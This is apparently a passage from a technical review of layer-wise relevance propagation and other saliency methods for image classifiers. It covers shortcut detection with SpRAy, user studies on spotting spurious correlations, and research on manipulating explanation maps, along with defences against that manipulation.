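The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four maps are linked in pairs, the first to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups.

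For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse maps. One highlights the horse and rider, and another highlights hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two highlight the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. These two are surely the same shortcut, and SpRAy probably separated them because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same square puts the tag in different cells. SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance lies, so different groups can reflect the same way of classifying. It found only one main group of horses when applied to the photographs themselves or to CaffeNet's maps.

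The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check on the method. SpRAy also found a pattern in the aeroplane class that they had missed when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. CaffeNet takes square images, so they had padded photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the edge, which produces plain blue bands above and below an aeroplane in flight. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance on those bands.

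They then filled the borders in other ways, and the results confirmed the shortcut that the heatmap had suggested, as edits had done for the tag. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, though part of that fall may be a reaction to the noise itself. Comparing two plain colours avoids this problem, and sky blue lowered the score considerably less than a random colour did. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the score, more so above and below the picture than at the sides.

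SpRAy can work with maps that aren't perfectly faithful, as long as they differ consistently between pictures that the classifier treats differently, because a person still has to inspect the groups and test any explanation drawn from them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger data sets by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering on a two-dimensional chart, where people can look for unusual groups.

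### Claims that rest on the maps alone

Researchers have drawn many other conclusions from LRP maps without making such edits. For example, Binder and colleagues observed that maps of animals concentrate more on the face for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet. This is true of the maps they looked at, but it does not show that GoogLeNet relies more on faces. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found GoogLeNet's maps sparser than CaffeNet's, and suggested that layer types such as Inception modules and normalisation might contribute. GoogLeNet also has smaller filters in its first layer. Any of these differences could change how LRP distributes relevance without changing which part of the animal matters most. To test whether GoogLeNet relies more on faces, one could cover the face, then an equally large part of the body, and compare how far each network's score falls.

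The same 2016 study proposed a measure of how much a classifier uses the surroundings of an object. It divides the average relevance of a pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, counting only positive relevance:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{mean relevance per pixel inside the box}}$$

The ratio can be low, which is supposed to mean that the classifier relies on the object, even when most of the relevance lies outside the box. For example, if a box of 100 pixels contains 50 units of relevance and the other 900 pixels contain 90, the average relevance per pixel is 0.5 inside the box and 0.1 outside it. The ratio is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, although 64% of the relevance lies outside the box.

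| Outside-to-inside ratio | Fisher vector classifier | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The ratio is an unreliable warning of shortcuts, as the two confirmed by editing show. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" has only the eighth-highest ratio of the 20 classes, behind sofas and potted plants. For CaffeNet, "aeroplane" has the lowest ratio, yet changing the borders of aeroplane pictures changed the score. A small tag or a narrow band has little effect on an average over a whole class. The ratio is also not a fair comparison of the two classifiers, because the Fisher vector maps spread relevance evenly over whole patches, which can move it across the edge of a box.

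A separate test gives some support to the high ratio for boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", which fits the idea that it had been detecting water. But this is one picture, and a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than its surroundings. Replacing the water in ordinary boat pictures would be a better test.

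In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on Adience, a set of 26,580 face photographs. They used composite LRP, with LRP-epsilon in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in the convolutions. They concluded from the maps that CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all recognise women mainly by the hairline and eyes, and men by the lower half of the face. They also concluded that a GoogLeNet first trained on ImageNet uses more of the face than one trained from random weights, which picks out single features such as eyebrows or the chin.

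They did not edit any hairlines or chins, but one of their experiments bears on the second conclusion. They trained networks on faces that software had stretched to fit a standard layout, then tested them on faces it had only rotated. GoogLeNet's accuracy on gender fell from 87.9% to 83.5% when training started from random weights, and from 91.0% to 89.6% when it started from ImageNet weights. This result is consistent with the maps, since a network that relied on several features might well cope better with a change in proportions, but it is also consistent with a network that used the same few features and had learned to recognise them more reliably. Swapping the hairlines or lower faces of men and women in otherwise unchanged photographs would test the claims directly.

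In the 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps to correct a conclusion drawn from accuracy. CaffeNet recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, which could mean that it used the hurdles. Its maps highlighted the horse and rider instead, so the researchers attributed the difference to the pose of a jumping horse photographed from the front. This explanation is plausible, but the maps can't confirm it. CaffeNet's aeroplane maps had revealed a shortcut that wasn't apparent from its low context ratio, and there might be another that isn't apparent from its horse maps. Erasing the hurdles would have shown whether CaffeNet relied on them.

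The study also compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on networks playing the video game Breakout, in which good players dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. As training went on, LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel, while sensitivity analysis assigned it none. The researchers count this in favour of LRP. The networks started to dig tunnels at about the same stage, which supports the timing of the LRP result. To test whether a network used the tunnel pixels, one could fill in the tunnel on the screen and check whether the network's estimate of its future reward changed.

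### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

If heatmaps mainly raise suspicions, it matters how often people suspect the right thing. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave a small convolutional network a shortcut by placing every bird in the training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed the shortcut without heatmaps.

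The maps did mark the background. When compared with a mask that puts all relevance there, the LRP-epsilon maps had an SSIM of 0.65 and those from a composite version of LRP had 0.69. LRP had no clear advantage, since the gradient scored 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.70. The scores also depend heavily on the mask. VarGrad scored 0.075 with this mask but 0.98, the highest of all 15 methods, when the researchers weighted the mask by the map of the background alone.

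They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and one kind of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. The study used gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, but not LRP. The median ratings for these methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for the one with the shortcut. People became more doubtful with two of the three methods, and most said that the map had not highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the network. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

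In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested shortcuts that are harder to notice than a background filling most of the picture. They used three signals as shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To make sure that a network used its shortcut, they added the signal to many pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, as the 2019 study had done with the car, and counted how many switched to the class linked with the signal. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

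They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP. When the picture contained the tag, the maps of both spurious and normal networks marked it. On the dog photographs, the spurious network's gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.71 with a mask of the tag, compared with 0.76 for the normal network's maps. The other three methods gave the spurious network the higher score, but by no more than 0.07. On the hand X-rays the gaps were larger, at 0.09 to 0.21. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

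When the picture had no tag, a reviewer could spot the spurious network from its maps only if they looked odd in some other way. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps did differ between the two networks, with an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. But a reviewer normally has no second network to compare with, and a difference in the maps would not show what was wrong.

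In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers told half of them about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept the user chooses affects a class, and influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

| Median rating | Normal network, people not told | Spurious network, people not told | Spurious network, people told |
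|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Telling people what to look for did not change that median. Only the people who used TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It states in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

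Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues showed people LRP maps. The 2020 paper cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues that did. LRP helped participants in that experiment understand a classifier but was of limited use for predicting its output on new images. LRP maps can expose a shortcut nobody suspected, such as the horse tag, at least to specialists who happen to look at the right pictures and have a second classifier's maps for comparison. But the same specialists can overlook a shortcut that is plainly visible in their maps, as they did with the aeroplane borders.

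### Removing a shortcut once it is known

Many methods for correcting a network need labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. SpRAy can supply those labels by sorting the relevance maps into groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested how well this works when data are scarce and the shortcut is almost always present. It compared five correction methods and ran the four that need labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

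SpRAy worked well on a simple demonstration in which half of the handwritten zeros were red and the maps fell into two distinct groups. In the main tests, it had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance. One reason may be the 2019 settings, which link each map to about six others when there are 500 maps. If only five pictures lack the shortcut, each of their maps can link to at most four of the others like it and must link to at least two maps of pictures with the shortcut, so the five can't form a separate group.

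The study found that explanation-based methods generally corrected networks better than other methods. This is only weak evidence for relevance maps, because LRP contributed only through SpRAy's labels. Two of the explanation-based methods find a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut, then remove it or train the network to ignore it. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses neither LRP nor SpRAy's labels. One of the study's two authors helped develop it.

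That method changes a picture slightly until the network's answer flips, then has a person, or a network known to be unbiased, judge whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The sports car with the pasted tag, labelled "not a horse", would be one such picture.

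## Changing the map while the prediction stays the same

Pasting a source tag onto a picture of a car changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer, so the classifier clearly relied on the tag. Researchers have also tried to change the map while keeping the answer fixed, by re-encoding the input, altering the photograph slightly or retraining the network. Two equal scores can come from different computations, in which case a faithful map should change too, so a changed map alone doesn't show that the map is unreliable. Each experiment therefore needs a check on whether the causal importance of the pixels changed along with the map.

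### Moving the zero point

The network $f = x_1 + x_2$ outputs 3 at the input (1, 2). If we add 3 to the first input of every example and subtract 3 in the bias, the network becomes $f = x_1 + x_2 - 3$ and the input becomes (4, 2), but the output is still 3. Gradient times input changes from (1, 2) to (4, 2), which reverses the ranking. LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input if the unit's total includes the bias. If it doesn't, LRP-0 gives (2, 1) for the shifted input, as does the z-plus rule, and the ranking is still reversed. Sensitivity analysis gives (1, 1) for both networks.

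In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that the first layer of any network can cancel a constant shift $m$ in this way, by changing its bias from $b$ to $b - w^T m$. They argued that a map should not change when the shift has no effect on the model, and called this requirement input invariance. They tested it on MNIST with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate.

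The gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced identical maps for the two versions, while gradient times input, LRP with a root point of zero, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different ones. Integrated gradients did produce identical maps when the baseline was a black image, because black shifted along with every other pixel value. Its maps differed again when the researchers added a checkerboard instead of a uniform shift, because their baseline was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value.

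They could even choose what the map would show. To give an image $x$ the gradient-times-input map $\hat s$, they added

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

to every input. The shifted image is then $\hat s$ divided by the gradient, and multiplying by the gradient gives back $\hat s$. With a hand-drawn cat as $\hat s$, and the shift limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible, a cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients.

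Kindermans and colleagues call the changed maps incorrect, but whether they are depends on the value that replaces the input. In the two-input example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1 before the shift and by 4 after it, and gradient times input gives exactly these scores. The scores differ because zero in the new encoding corresponds to −3 in the old one. The same replacement as before is to set the shifted $x_1$ to 3, which lowers the output by 1.

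The zero point is therefore part of the explanation, and a reader who doesn't know it can't interpret the map. GoogLeNet's input has the mean colour subtracted, so LRP-0 in effect compares each pixel with that colour. If the subtraction were folded into the first layer's biases and the network were given raw pixel values, the class scores would be the same, apart from some discrepancies caused by the padded borders, but LRP-0 would compare each pixel with black. The inverted colour encoding in the watermark experiments had a similar effect on LRP-epsilon.

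### Small changes to the photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the images without changing the network. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, had classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They used a program to search for changes that drew relevance away from the highest-scoring pixels or moved the map's centre as far as possible, and kept only images whose predicted class stayed the same. In a picture of a trailer truck, another version of the attack moved the highlight to a cloud above the truck.

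Random changes of plus or minus 8 disturbed the details of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. For the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. Deliberate changes disrupted the maps far more, though integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. The researchers did not attack LRP under that name, but they did attack deep Taylor decomposition in a smaller test on 100 images.

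Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did attack LRP, using z-plus in every layer except the first. They also aimed for a specific result. Their program altered a photograph $x$ until its map $h$ matched a target map $h^t$ from a different photograph, by minimising

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

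where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered photograph and $g$ the network's output. The second term keeps the output nearly constant. In one example, a picture of a dog ends up with the map of a cat.

They ran this attack on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and PatternAttribution. For all six, the altered maps closely resembled their targets, as measured by SSIM, correlation and squared error, while the photographs looked almost unchanged. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and LRP maps could also be manipulated on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. PatternAttribution, which passed every test of input invariance, was as vulnerable to this attack as the other methods.

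### Bends in the surface of equal output

The two-input network used throughout, $f = x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2)$, shows how a map can change so quickly. The points where its output is 2 form a line with a corner at (1, 1). The line is level to the right of the corner and rises to the left. The gradient is at right angles to the line, so it changes direction abruptly at the corner. Moving along the line from (1.1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1) passes the corner without changing the output.

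| | Input (1.1, 1) | Input (0.9, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity analysis | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| LRP-0 | (0, 2) | (0.9, 1.1) |
| z-plus | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.9, 1.1) |
| Gradient after smoothing, β = 1 | (0.37, 1.42) | (0.43, 1.33) |
| Fall in f when each input becomes zero | (1, 2) | (0.9, 2) |

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. It applies to networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU called softplus,

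$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0)\ \le\ \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface of equal output in that neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. A gradient map can therefore change a lot if the surface bends sharply, or if two images that look alike are far apart along it. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound does not limit how much the map can change.

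The theorem covers only the gradient, though the researchers expect a similar result for propagation methods. In the table, the z-plus scores change little at the corner, though their order flips. Corners alone therefore don't explain why z-plus maps of VGG-16 were so easy to manipulate. Small pixel changes may build up into larger changes in the activations of later layers, which z-plus uses to distribute relevance.

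The theorem also suggests a remedy. Computing a map with softplus in place of the ReLU, with $\beta$ around 1, smooths the map and leaves the classifier unchanged. In the small network, this makes the two gradient maps nearly equal. On VGG-16, it recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs, for both LRP and the gradient. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed maps directly, but the resulting maps matched their targets less closely. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but takes more computation, because it needs a separate map for each of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image.

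As $\beta$ fell, the gradient maps also looked more like LRP maps, so some of the visible difference between LRP and sensitivity analysis may be a difference in smoothness. One drawback of a smoothed map is that it describes a network with a different activation function from the network that classified the photograph.

### Whether the map was right to change

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the gradient method is broken. Each map correctly gives the local slopes at its own image, and the slopes differ because the network itself is fragile. This is a good defence of sensitivity analysis as a measure of slopes, but it doesn't help someone who reads the map as causal importance. In the table, the effect of setting each input to zero hardly changes, while the sensitivity scores go from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

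On a real network, causal importance could also change. The attacks hold the photograph's score steady, but they do not constrain the score after a patch is replaced. A perturbation might make the network rely less on a dog's ears and more on its paws without changing the photograph's score, and a faithful map would then have to change too.

One could test this by replacing patches of the altered photograph, first in the order given by the old map and then in the order given by the new one. Dombrowski and colleagues do not report such a test. Still, the network is unlikely to have come to rely on a cat-shaped region of a dog picture just because the researchers picked that target. The attack succeeded with randomly chosen targets, so if all the new maps were right, nearly invisible changes could make the network depend on almost any part of a picture.

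*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the relative change in the map with the relative change in the input, the network's internal activations or its logits. A large change in the map is less suspicious if the activations also changed a lot. This check is only partial because activations can change without changing how important each pixel is, so replacing patches would be more informative.

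### Retraining a network to produce a chosen map

Someone who controls the network can change its heatmaps without altering the photographs. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to keep classifying correctly while giving misleading maps. They used composite LRP, taking the relevance values at the last convolutional layer or block. The table gives the share of maps that changed as intended and the accuracy of the networks trained to fool LRP.

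| Composite LRP, in % | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance moved to the picture's border | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highest scores suppressed | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of the map shifted | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Maps for elephant and fire engine swapped | 94.5 and 95.0 | 34.0 and 31.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Accuracy before | 72.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Accuracy after | 70.4 to 71.8 | 73.0 to 74.7 | 71.9 to 72.8 |

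The first three rows cover 10,000 validation images not used for fine-tuning. The fourth covers 200 composite pictures containing both objects. The researchers set a separate success threshold for each row by hand, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. Manipulating the coarse LRP maps also changed the pixel-level maps. On VGG19, the swap succeeded at that level in 97% of cases for the elephant and 96% for the fire engine.

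Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points, so some predictions did change. The networks may also have changed what they relied on, in which case the new maps could be right. Heo and colleagues tested this possibility with AOPC, but only on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to suppress the highest scores in its Grad-CAM maps. Removing patches in the order of the original map lowered the scores of the original and new networks almost equally. Removing them in the order of the manipulated map lowered both networks' scores less than random removal did. The new network therefore still relied on much the same regions, but its map no longer highlighted them. They did not run this test for LRP, so we can't be sure that its altered maps were equally wrong.

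Adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 manipulated to fool LRP did not expose the manipulation, because the network's accuracy fell at about the same rate as the original's. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, since getting a convincingly false map from VGG19 meant losing about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy.

### A loan classifier with redundant inputs

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. A bank scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient exposes the discrimination at once. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and changes the score to

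$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} + 1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$$

The last term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1000, so gender seems to matter very little. For a man with an income of 0.5, gradient times input and LRP-0 give scores of 0.9, about 200 and −200.

The new map is faithful to what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Setting this applicant's taxes to zero changes the score by 200, but such a person can't exist, because nobody in the data has an income of 0.5 and pays no tax. Among possible applicants, changing gender moves the score by 1.8, while going from the lowest income to the highest, with taxes to match, moves it by at most 0.1. A removal test that replaced one number at a time would therefore support the misleading map. The same could happen with photographs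 if grey squares or noise strongly affect a network's output but never appear in ordinary use.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that realistic data vary in only $d$ of $D$ possible directions. Then for any classifier, there is another that gives the same output on all such data but whose map, after suitable scaling, differs from a chosen target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. This is possible because training fixes the classifier's slopes only along the directions in which the data vary, so its slopes in the other directions can be chosen freely. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and, in ReLU networks, LRP-epsilon. The proof for LRP-epsilon relies on its equivalence to gradient times input.

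The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, so the researchers also trained networks to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. For LRP they used z-plus with a special first-layer rule, which the theorem does not cover. The manipulated maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target across the methods they tried. When they manipulated the LRP maps, accuracy fell from 92.47% to 92.08% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and by no more than 0.04 points for smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers did not test whether the networks had come to depend on the pixels of the 42 by removing them.

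Their remedy is to project the map, keeping only the part that lies along the data. In the loan example, both classifiers then get the gradient map (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender again ranks highest. For images, the researchers had to estimate the directions along which the data lie. They used each image's nearest neighbours for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they needed an image-compressing network and about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they say that ImageNet is challenging and requires a lot of computation. Even when they trained networks to defeat the projected maps, these maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones.

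### Certified pixels and newer defences

Smoothing and projection make manipulation harder without ruling it out. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, the 2025 comparison in which LRP and RISE had the best overall balance, provides a guarantee against small changes to the image. The method divides the pixels of a map into the top $K$ per cent and the rest, and repeats this for 100 noisy copies of the image. It certifies a pixel if the results show, with high confidence, that the pixel would land on the same side in more than a fraction $\tau$ of all noisy copies. Otherwise it leaves the pixel undecided. A certified pixel keeps its status under any change to the image whose total (Euclidean) size is below

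$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the standard settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$.

At the pixel level on ResNet-18, only RISE had a larger share of certified pixels than LRP, and the other methods based on backward passes had almost none. LRP used the same composite as in the tests on grids of photographs, with z-plus in the convolutions. The researchers tested LRP on four convolutional networks but not on the vision transformer, and used 100 images throughout.

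These certificates cover only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255, as the attack on SqueezeNet presumably allowed, gives a total change of size about 12, more than a hundred times the certified radius. The guarantee also covers only the vote over noisy copies, not an ordinary LRP map of the same photograph.

A stable map is not necessarily faithful either. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the largest shares of certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grids that located the right object no better than chance. LRP located objects much better, but part of its stability could come from the z-plus rule, whose maps depend little on the upper layers and so are less likely to change when activations there change.

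Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, extended guarantees to changes in the weights. They calculate an upper limit on how far a gradient-based map can move when either the input or the weights change by a bounded amount, and train networks to keep that limit low. Of the training methods they tested, only theirs produced certified networks on all six data sets. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that smaller weights limit how fast the gradient can change, and recommends weight decay, a simpler and common training technique that keeps weights small.

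*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds a trade-off in one such defence, adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for slightly altered images. This training makes gradient maps sparser and steadier under noise, but it can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps restored that stability and kept most of the sparsity.

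Recent papers describe attacks on newer methods and models. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to give misleading class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) and proposes a map based on the full decision instead of a single logit. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steers the maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, towards chosen targets without changing the predictions.
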